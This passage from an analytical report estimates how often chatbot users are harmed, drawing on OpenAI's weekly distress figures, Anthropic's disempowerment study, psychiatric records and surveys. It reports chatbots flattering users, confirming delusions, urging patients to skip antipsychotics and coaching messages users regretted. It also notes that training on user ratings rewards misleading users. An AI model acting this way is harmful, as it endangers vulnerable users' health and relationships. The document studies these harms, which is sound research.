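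OpenAI has since made tests for delusions, mania and emotional reliance part of its checks before each release. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further change, meant for dangers that build up gradually. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can consult them in later conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model that May, safe replies in difficult tests that spanned several conversations rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting levels, so the 39% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 56% or from 70% to 97%. A suicidal user would face about fifteen times as many unsafe replies in the first case as in the second.

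## Company measurements across all users

Only the companies can count how many users are suicidal or losing touch with reality, because only they have everyone's conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one large measurement. OpenAI's, from October 2025, counts users who seemed to be in distress. Anthropic's, from January 2026, counts conversations in which its chatbot Claude could have led someone astray. Neither counts people who took drastic action because a chatbot urged them to.

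### OpenAI's weekly percentages

OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even tiny percentages came to a lot of people.

| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
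| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one sign, so the total is between 1.2 million and 3 million. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to "millions of people" whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. That description is right if the two groups are mostly separate, but if most of the emotionally dependent users were also suicidal, the number would be closer to one million.

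To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem, reviewed them with outside mental health experts and searched real traffic for matching conversations. It doesn't say how many conversations it examined. It calls the results an initial analysis, warns that they may change materially, and says later measurements may not be comparable.

The last column gives a rough idea of how much these people wrote. Assuming the average user sends 25 messages a week, people with signs of psychosis or mania sent an average of about four messages showing those signs. That is far below the pace of Bowen Wan or Allan Brooks, so most of the 560,000 people were probably not in a long delusional spiral that week.

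All three rows describe what users wrote, not what ChatGPT replied. The 1.2 million figure covers both someone who mentions a plan to die and calls the crisis line ChatGPT gives them, and someone whom ChatGPT encourages for four hours, as it did Zane Shamblin. Many of these people would have been ill or suicidal even if they had never used ChatGPT. The percentages help estimate how many users are vulnerable, but not how often the chatbot urges those users to act.

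OpenAI probably knows more about how often its chatbot gives substandard replies than it has published. It reported that its October 2025 update cut such replies by 65%. To calculate that figure, it needed some estimate of the rate before and after the update, and it released neither.

OpenAI's test results can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people a week get a response that falls short. The updated model fell short in 9% of the suicide test conversations, which would equal 108,000 people a week, but those conversations were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

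### False alarms when events are rare

An automated detector misses some people who are in trouble and flags some who are not. When trouble is rare, the people flagged by mistake can outnumber those flagged correctly, because far more people are not in trouble. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

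Here are three invented scenarios for a million users. In each, the detector catches 80% of the users who show signs of psychosis or mania.

| Users with real signs | Real cases caught | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| 500 | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| 100 | 80 | 620 | 700 |

All three cases would produce OpenAI's figure of 0.07%, although the true share is eight times as high in the first row as in the last. In the last row, nearly nine in ten flags are wrong, even though the detector wrongly flags only about one in 1,600 unaffected users.

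OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, but it doesn't say whether it corrected the published percentages for them. If it didn't, fewer users may have shown real signs of psychosis or mania than the 0.07% suggests. The suicide figure is probably more reliable, because an explicit statement of intent is easier to detect than a delusion. Both figures also leave out people in trouble who never mention it, such as someone with psychosis who only asks ChatGPT for recipes.

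### What Anthropic measured

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring the chatbot's influence. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, one at the University of Toronto and one at ACS Research. They took a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025 and looked for signs that Claude was disempowering people, meaning that users ended up with false beliefs, made value judgments that were not really their own, or acted against their own values.

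The analysis had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. About 110,000 remained, or 7%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.
3. If the potential was moderate or severe, the model looked for signs in the conversation that the distortion had really happened.
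4. The system grouped similar conversations and wrote a summary of each group, so that no researcher had to read private messages.

The second and third steps distinguish potential disempowerment from *actualised* disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes what the patient believes about an illness. Any doctor therefore has the *potential* to disempower a patient, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor uses this power. The researchers call disempowerment actualised when the user appears to have adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

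| What Claude could distort | What "severe" means | Severe potential | Actualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented facts | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Values | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

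The last column includes conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so actualised distortion of actions can be slightly more common than severe potential for it.

The "actions" row sounds closest to drastic action, but its severity scale measures how much the user delegates, not how dangerous the act is. A man who has Claude write every text message to his girlfriend and then plan his working day could score "severe", while a woman who stops her epilepsy tablets on a chatbot's advice might score only "moderate" because she followed it on a single matter.

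Most of what users handed over to Claude was personal. Relationships were the most common subject, followed by careers. In one group of conversations with severe potential, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word and told users how many hours to wait before sending them, and the users came back for the next message. A group with moderate potential consisted of about 50 requests for complete news articles that would get past AI detectors. Other groups involved medical treatment, large financial decisions and emergencies, so they may include some drastic actions, but the study does not include a count of them.

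Violence is rare in these results partly because, in the first step, the small model also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. The researchers didn't think Claude should empower those users. If Jaswant Singh Chail had described his plan to Claude, the system would probably have discarded the conversation. The study therefore can't show how often chatbots encourage violence.

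The "beliefs" row may be more relevant to the cases in this report. In conversations with severe potential, Claude agreed with users who believed they were under surveillance or were prophets, often using emphatic words such as "CONFIRMED". This is grade 2 on the scale of involvement, and it resembles what ChatGPT told Stein-Erik Soelberg about his mother.

### Users who acted

The sample contained roughly 720 conversations with actualised distortion of beliefs and 270 with actualised distortion of actions. The published summaries describe about 50 of each.

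The people in the first group had come to believe in conspiracies, surveillance or hidden romantic feelings, and Claude had agreed with them. Some cancelled subscriptions or prepared public announcements. Others sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or moved house. The summary mentions financial losses, legal trouble and damage to health. Most of these users still believed what Claude had told them.

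The people in the second group sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, usually to a partner, a former partner or a relative. Many regretted it immediately. They told Claude that it had made them do stupid things, that the message hadn't sounded like them, or that they should have trusted their intuition. Some had lost a relationship or made a family conflict worse.

The researchers often identified this kind of distortion by the user's regret, because they couldn't otherwise tell that an action went against the user's values. They would not have counted a user who sent the same message and was happy with it, so these cases don't show that people usually regret acting on Claude's advice.

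Moving house or ending a long relationship because of a false belief could count as drastic action, but the summaries don't show how many people did these things or whether Claude suggested them. Even if all 990 conversations had involved drastic action at Claude's urging, they would make up only one conversation in 1,500. The real share must be far smaller, since the 990 include cancelled subscriptions and awkward texts.

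Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actualised distortion are probably too low, because people seldom go back and tell a chatbot what they did. This is plausible, particularly for the most serious acts, since someone who has been arrested or hospitalised is unlikely to return to the same conversation and describe it.

But false alarms could make the count too high. About 13,000 conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort actions, and the model flagged actualised distortion in around 270 of them. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 13,000, those errors would account for nearly half of the 270. The researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples for checking this part of the system. They argue that a detector prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious mistakes when they searched for those examples. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't measure the false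 alarm rate.

Distortion was more likely to become actual when users were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This pattern fits the cases of Gavalas and Wongbandue, but it doesn't prove that attachment makes people act, since lonely people may be more likely both to become attached and to do what a chatbot suggests.

### From conversations to people

A rate per conversation looks small until it is multiplied by the number of conversations a person has. Suppose someone has 200 a year, or about four a week, and each carries a 1 in 6,000 chance of severe potential to distort actions. If each conversation is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in a year is:

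**1 − (5,999 / 6,000)^200 = 3.3%**

At ChatGPT's present size, that would be about 40 million people if the conversations were independent, which they almost certainly are not. Handing over decisions in several areas of life is a habit that a person will probably repeat, so the same number of conversations comes from fewer people.

Take 100,000 users with 200 conversations each. They have 20 million conversations in a year, of which about 3,300 are severe. The number of people affected depends on how many of these each affected person has:

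| Severe conversations per affected user | Users affected | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,333 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 667 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 167 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 33 | 0.03% |

So 3% is close to the upper limit for users with this many conversations. The study can't show which row is right, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately and didn't follow users over time.

A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), does suggest that a few people account for much of Claude's use. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, of which about 639,000 remained after keeping only one per user. If Claude had 20 million equally active users, a random sample of that size would contain only about 25,000 repeats, not 361,000. Some users must therefore be far more active than others, unless the sampling favoured repeats. Heavy users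 aren't necessarily heavily dependent on Claude, since some may be programmers. Still, a yearly share between 0.1% and 1% seems more likely than 3%.

OpenAI's percentages already count people, but only over a single week, and the yearly share depends on how many of the same users reappear from week to week. The yearly share of users who show signs of suicidal planning is 0.15% if they are the same users every week and about 7.5% if they are different users each week. For psychosis or mania, the range is 0.07% to 3.6%. A person can be suicidal for a few days or for years, so the true yearly shares are probably well inside both ranges.

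### The rise during 2025

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It increased sharply around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

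The new models may have contributed to the rise, but it was gradual. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Alternatively, people may have stopped sending feedback about simple errors as Claude made fewer of them, leaving a larger share of emotional conversations in the sample. A shift towards riskier subjects can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

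Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs or acted against their values also became more common in the summer of 2025, but declined towards the end of the year. The evidence that harm grew is therefore weaker than the evidence that the potential for harm grew.

The ratings also help explain why the problem is hard to remove through training. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average. Ratings fell below average when users had acted against their own values, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. Training on such ratings, which OpenAI partly blamed for its sycophantic GPT-4o update, would therefore reward a model for misleading users who hadn't noticed.

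### How far to trust the figures

Neither company has published an outside audit of its counts. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers, rated replies and advised on its approach, but none of this work involves checking how many users its detectors flag. Two of the four researchers on the Claude study came from outside Anthropic, but they supervised the project. Mrinank Sharma, of Anthropic, ran all the experiments.

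Anthropic published its full instructions for rating conversations, so another company could apply the same method to its own chatbot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four outside organisations will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. These organisations could in principle check how well OpenAI detects users in crisis, but the announcement isn't a promise to audit the percentages from 2025.

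OpenAI staff can review only a small share of ChatGPT messages by hand. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to go through millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

Errors in the Claude study's ratings could greatly change its count of severe cases. To test the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. A one-level error matters because severe potential to distort actions was much rarer than moderate potential. Moderate potential appeared in about one conversation in 113, or about 13,000 in the whole sample, and severe potential in one in 6,000, or about 250. If the model had rated 1% of the moderate conversations as severe, about half of the severe ratings would be wrong. Sharma and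 colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

Claude's users may also be unusual. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where potential for disempowerment was very rare. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential. A service whose users talk mostly about their private lives, such as Replika, would probably have a much higher overall rate even if its model behaved exactly like Claude. The researchers expect rates to differ between companies for this reason and because models behave differently. Anthropic argues in its summary that the patterns are not unique to Claude. That is likely, but the rates in the table apply only to Claude in one week of December 2025.

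### Newer disclosures

In Anthropic's newer study of personal guidance, about 6% of the 639,000 users had asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. An automated rater flagged 9% of these conversations as sycophantic, with higher rates for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). Roughly one user in 190 therefore got sycophantic personal advice in the sampled conversation, which makes it much more common than severe distortion.

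One of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy is telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". That would be grade 3 urging towards a drastic action. But the 9% also includes much milder replies, such as too much praise for an expensive purchase, and Anthropic doesn't separate them. It also couldn't see what users did afterwards. It suggests interviewing them later, which would be a much better way to measure compliance than searching conversations for regret.

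OpenAI has not updated its weekly percentages from October 2025. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes tests that simulate long conversations, but gives no new estimate of how many users are in distress. If the October 2025 percentages still held at 1.2 billion weekly users, 840,000 people a week would show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million would show signs of suicidal planning. Those percentages may no longer hold, since both the users and the models have changed.

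In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. At about the same time, an outside report found that safeguards meant to alert parents to a suicidal teenager had failed (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). If OpenAI uses a similar system to produce its prevalence figures, it may also be missing some adults in crisis.

OpenAI also said that it had referred more than 200 cases to the police between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is about one for every 6 million weekly users. In these cases, staff presumably feared that someone would come to harm, and there is no sign that ChatGPT had encouraged the users. The number also depends on OpenAI's threshold for calling the police, which Jesse Van Rootselaar's account did not meet in 2025. The company gave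 no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026) and no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*).

OpenAI publishes regular counts on other sensitive subjects. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation and 28 emergency requests from governments for the first half of 2026. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has also promised a Community Safety Report for 2027. Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published measurements comparable to OpenAI's and Anthropic's, although chatbots from all three appear in the known cases.

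## Psychiatric records

A psychiatrist who learns that a patient has been up all night talking to ChatGPT may well write it down, even if no reporter or lawyer hears of it. Unlike most of the tallies, hospital notes therefore don't depend on press interest. They also describe people a clinician has examined, whereas OpenAI's percentages do not. Two research groups, one in Denmark and one in Tennessee, have searched such notes on a large scale.

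### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

The public psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region covers about 1.4 million inhabitants. Researchers at Aarhus University searched the notes of every patient who had contact with the service between September 2022 and 12 June 2025, a total of 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each that ChatGPT had supplied at their request. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients.

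Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged that a chatbot may have contributed to the symptoms of 38 patients. Of these, eleven had delusions, six were suicidal or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. Smaller groups had other symptoms, such as mania and compulsive checking. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, for example to understand their illness or to feel less lonely.

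Thirty-eight in 53,974 is about 1 in 1,400 patients. Because the service covers a whole region, the count also gives a rate for the population:

**38 / (1.4 million inhabitants × 2.8 years) = about 1 per 100,000 inhabitants a year**

For delusions alone, the rate is about 3 per million inhabitants. Many inhabitants never used a chatbot, so the rate per user must be higher. If a third of inhabitants used one, it would be three times as high.

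The researchers warn that their results don't give the true incidence of harm. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and the search missed notes that named a chatbot such as Replika or Gemini but contained none of the search terms. These problems make the count too low, but the standard for harm may make it too high, because a patient was counted if a chatbot had *potentially* made things worse. Asking a chatbot about suicide methods was enough. If the chatbot merely answered, that would be grade 1 on the scale of involvement.

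Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the group, calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. Notes of possible harm became more common over time, which he attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. He is probably right that many cases remain hidden, but he is not a neutral judge of how many, because he had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis.

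### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, looked for AI-related words in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's notes on people who had received mental health care. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and discarded incidental matches, which left 73 patients.

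In 28 of these, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. The researchers call this "AI psychosis", which is not an official diagnosis. Another 17 patients had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had used a chatbot. A delusion about AI is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot caused it.

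| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients receiving mental health care | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Possible harm of any kind | 38 (1 in 1,400) | Not measured |
| Worsened delusions or psychosis | 11 (1 in 4,900) | 28 (1 in 7,700) |

Comparing 1 in 1,400 with 1 in 7,700 overstates the difference between the two hospitals, because the Danish figure includes eating disorders, anxiety and much else. The figures in the last row are closer, and with only 11 Danish cases, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

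Neither rate gives the risk for someone who already has psychosis. Bergson and colleagues describe their figure of 0.013% as conditional on a psychosis diagnosis, but they obtained it by dividing by all 215,712 people who received mental health care. They don't report how many of those people had a psychotic disorder. The rate among them would be about 1 in 150 if 2% did, and 1 in 770 if 10% did.

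They also say that 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's percentages for psychosis and mania (0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages). The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the hospital figure covers more than three years and counts only patients whose chatbot use seemed to make them worse.

Vanderbilt may not be a typical hospital either. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), its clinicians began the search after noticing more patients with delusions about AI. A hospital where nobody had noticed such patients would have had less reason to look, and might have found fewer.

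### First episodes and the role of the chatbot

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. A chatbot that is always available and usually agrees could do them a lot of harm. But doctors also take a fuller history from new patients and look harder for a cause, so they may be more likely to record harmful chatbot use in a first episode.

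Of the 28 patients with a first psychotic episode, 25 had already taken psychiatric medication and 16 had already been in a psychiatric hospital. Only about a third of the self-selected accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* mentioned an earlier mental illness. Hospitals and support groups seem to see rather different people, but part of the difference may come from relatives leaving out a diagnosis when they fill in a form.

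Bergson and colleagues sorted the 28 patients by the chatbot's role, using four categories that the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors had proposed:

| Role | What it means | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | The chatbot worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | The chatbot became the focus of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | The chatbot set off symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
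| Co-author | The chatbot and patient developed a harmful story together | 0 |

One patient fitted none of the categories. Chatbots were catalysts in only a few cases, which suggests that they rarely make a healthy person psychotic, at least among people who reach this hospital.

The zero for co-authors is harder to believe, because users and chatbots built up delusions together throughout the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied. The most likely explanation is that doctors' notes seldom include the conversation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and researchers at Stanford hope to learn more from patients' chat logs, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal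 the secrets of AI psychosis*. One of them, Karthik Sarma, calls the link between psychosis and heavy chatbot use a "chicken and egg" problem.

Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases (86%) date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This timing is only weak evidence that GPT-4o was riskier than other models. Roughly nine-tenths of all ChatGPT use up to April 2026 came after that release, going by OpenAI's announced user numbers, so about 25 of the 28 cases would be expected to fall in that period even if every model were equally risky. The period also includes months when newer models had replaced GPT-4o as the default.

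### What the notes miss

Chatbots came up for only 0.2% of patients in the Danish notes, but surveys that ask people directly find that chatbot use is common. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a Dutch survey of 771 adults with a current or past mental health condition, 38% of whom had talked to generative AI about psychological complaints. In a similar American sample of 499 people, 49% had used a chatbot for mental health support.

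Chatbots were less popular in the early part of the Danish study. But even if only one in ten of those patients had used one, chatbot use would appear in the notes of about one user in 43. Multiplying the 38 harmed patients by 43 gives about 1,600, which is probably too many, because a doctor is more likely to record that a chatbot confirmed a patient's delusion than that it helped with a job application. The true number of harmed patients probably lies between 38 and 1,600, and we can't narrow that range much from the notes.

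Some doctors learn about a patient's chatbot use only if a relative happens to mention it, which is unlikely when the patient lives alone. Keith Sakata, the San Francisco psychiatrist who reported 12 hospitalised patients in 2025, heard about it from relatives in some cases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

Patients and clinicians now discuss AI use more. Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026) reports on an American Psychological Association survey of 1,242 psychologists in April 2026, in which three in four said that patients had spoken about using AI. But a psychologist could answer yes because of a single patient, and may not have recorded the conversation in the patient's notes.

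Psychiatric records omit people who never see a psychiatrist, including those who die before anyone realises they are ill and those who recover on their own. They may also omit people treated in other departments. A search of psychiatric notes could easily have missed Thongbue Wongbandue, who had a fall, and Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, although theirs are two of the clearest cases of people acting on what a chatbot wrote.

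### Clinicians' own counts

In January 2026, The New York Times reported what more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists had said about their patients' chatbot use. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises the report. The clinicians mentioned some benefits, such as practising social skills, but most of the effects they described were harmful.

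A psychologist at Vanderbilt saw seven patients in one year whose delusions grew after long conversations with AI. Bergson and colleagues found only about 12 such patients a year in the whole medical centre's records after May 2024. One psychologist may have seen most of them, particularly in a clinic that specialises in psychosis. Otherwise, the records search must have missed some. The seven may also be among the 28, so adding the two counts could count some patients twice.

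One of the few figures on violence comes from a forensic psychiatrist at the University of California, Davis. In the previous year she had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies, and a chatbot had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crime. Both had come to believe they had a messianic role. That is about 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 22%. Courts send forensic psychiatrists defendants who may be mentally ill, so the share among all violent offenders is surely much lower. Nothing in the summary indicates that a chatbot encouraged either crime.

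Clinicians with a striking story were probably more likely to talk to the newspaper. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), Torous says that what clinicians see in emergency departments and outpatient clinics "seems very different" from the picture in the press.

### Getting worse and following advice

The two record studies classify patients by symptoms or by the chatbot's role in the illness, and neither shows whether a patient acted on a chatbot's urging. A patient can become much sicker while talking to a chatbot without doing anything it proposes, and a healthy person with no delusions can get into serious trouble by following its advice. Anywhere from none to all of the 28 Vanderbilt patients might have done something drastic because a chatbot urged it.

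Individual case reports contain more detail, but there are few of them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 articles on the subject, of which only seven dealt mainly with psychosis. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) refers to 35 "reported instances", but most are reviews, opinion pieces or studies of other questions, including a 2005 experiment that predates modern chatbots. One of the real cases, a 56-year-old man who thought he was being watched and died in a homicide-suicide, closely resembles Stein-Erik Soelberg. If he is the same man, the paper counts a case from the newspapers as clinical evidence.

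The best-known example of someone who acted without being ill first is a man who poisoned himself with bromide. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old with no psychiatric history who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and ate it for three months, which made him psychotic. He arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate (Dolan, 2025, *His psychosis was a mystery*).

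His doctors never saw the conversation, so its grade is uncertain. It is grade 4 if ChatGPT recommended eating bromide, but grade 1 if he asked what can replace chloride and ChatGPT treated it as a chemistry question, giving an answer that would make sense for cleaning products. OpenAI pointed Live Science to its terms, under which the service is not for diagnosing or treating illness.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) draws on the chat logs of "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional who became ill without following any dangerous instruction. After 36 hours without sleep, and while taking a prescribed stimulant, she asked GPT-4o to help her find a digital version of her dead brother. It warned her that it could not replace him or download his consciousness, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Hours later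 she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with him.

She recovered within a week but relapsed three months later, after another stretch of poor sleep. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". The report's full account makes clear that her psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic, so the abstract's statement that she had stopped it is not evidence that she was complying with the chatbot. The case is grade 2 because there is no sign that the chatbot urged a drastic act. It also seems to be among those that clinicians described to The New York Times, and it is the first entry in the list of 35.

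*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who refused an antipsychotic and told staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. He had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, then slept about five hours in six nights, and he talked to GPT-4o throughout. When he asked what mania was, the chatbot replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic, olanzapine, which the emergency department had prescribed.

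This counts as urging, but it may not have made much difference. He accepted olanzapine once he was on the ward, and he recovered even though he refused it again weeks later. The hospital had restricted his chatbot use by then, so he might well have refused it the first time without ChatGPT. In the same transcript, ChatGPT sensibly advised him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to publish a two-hour recording of his thoughts. There is no report that he quit or published the recording, but he had little time to do either because he reached hospital about a week after taking the drugs.

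The fourth patient followed a chatbot's advice for longer. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old in his first psychotic episode who spent hours a day with a chatbot he called "Noah". When he worried about his antipsychotic, the chatbot agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. After six weeks on the drug he had barely improved. His doctors switched him to a monthly injection, and over the next three months his delusions weakened.

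If the details are accurate, this is grade 3 and a fairly clear case of consequential compliance, though patients with psychosis often skip medication without any encouragement. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas also call their account a "vignette", so the patient may be a composite. It still shows how a case could go missing from the records. His doctors learned about Noah because a peer-support worker had gained his trust. Otherwise, they would probably have recorded that the drug didn't work.

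## Surveys and experiments on following a chatbot's advice

Doctors often don't know what a chatbot told a patient, let alone whether the patient did it. Researchers can use surveys to ask people, including those who never see a doctor, and experiments to check what people do after a chatbot advises them. Surveys and experiments provide the best evidence on the third factor in the rate, the chance that a user acts on a chatbot's urging, although nearly all of that evidence concerns modest acts.

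### Counting through acquaintances

A survey of 4,000 people would probably miss a problem that affects one person in 10,000. But if each respondent reports on 150 people they know, the survey covers about 600,000 people.

In August 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried this with readers of his blog, without telling them the subject in advance. For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he asked 4,156 readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" meant themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends, which he took to be about 150 people. The readers reported 77 cases:

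**77 / (4,156 × 150) = about 1 in 8,000**

He thought chatbots had been popular for only "a year or so", so he treated the figure as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

To check the method, he also asked respondents how many people close to them were called Michael. Their answers implied 1.2% of people, close to the true American figure of 1.3%. A similar question about identical twins also gave a nearly correct figure, so 150 is probably about the right number of acquaintances. But a breakdown is harder to report accurately than a name, because people may not know that a friend has had one, or may mistake an odd enthusiasm for one.

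The readers' descriptions suggest that the second mistake was common. Alexander could classify 60 cases:

| What the reader described | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic illness before the chatbot | 19 |
| Other risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| Odd new ideas, but no clear psychosis | 16 |
| Psychosis with no earlier risk factor | 6 |

Counting only the last group gives his strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 people a year. This is based on only six cases, so the true rate could be about double the estimate or less than half of it by chance alone. A reader may also not have known about a friend's earlier illness, or may not have mentioned it.

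ChatGPT had been out for nearly three years by then, so some of the 77 cases may have been more than a year old, which would make both yearly rates too high. Alexander's readers use AI more than most people, but they are also richer and better educated, and he guessed that these differences roughly cancel out. Two readers with a friend in common could report the same case twice, but they would also count their healthy mutual friends twice, so double counting affects the rates less than it seems.

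The loose estimate is about 35 times the rate of chatbot-related delusions in the Danish patient notes. The notes miss many cases, which could explain part of the gap. But Alexander's survey didn't measure what the friends did, so it helps estimate how many people are vulnerable, but not how many of them take drastic action. Someone who became very interested in crystals could count as a case, as could someone who left their family.

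### Surveys of people who took advice

Health surveys come closer to measuring action. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report on a survey of more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider. They put this at 14 million adults. That looks too high, because only a quarter of adults said they had used AI for health information at all, and 14% of that group is about 9 million people.

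The published figures don't distinguish skipping a visit for a cold, which can be sensible, from skipping one for chest pain, which can be dangerous. They also don't show that a chatbot urged anyone to stay at home. Someone might have skipped a visit after getting only a factual answer about how long a cold lasts, which would be grade 1 on the scale of involvement.

Only 4% of these users strongly trusted the information, so at least 10% skipped a visit because of information they did not strongly trust. This suggests that people can act on a chatbot's answer without being convinced by it. Age may also matter, as KFF, a health research organisation, found in early 2026 that younger adults were more likely than older ones to use AI for health advice and then not follow up with a doctor.

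On money and relationships, the surveys mostly measure how many people asked a chatbot for advice, not how many followed it. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) covers Americans who use chatbots for personal purposes. This group makes up 27% of adult internet users, partly because it includes anyone who uses a chatbot for amusement. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 41% of the group had consulted a chatbot about major financial questions, 39% about their career or education and 31% about major family issues.

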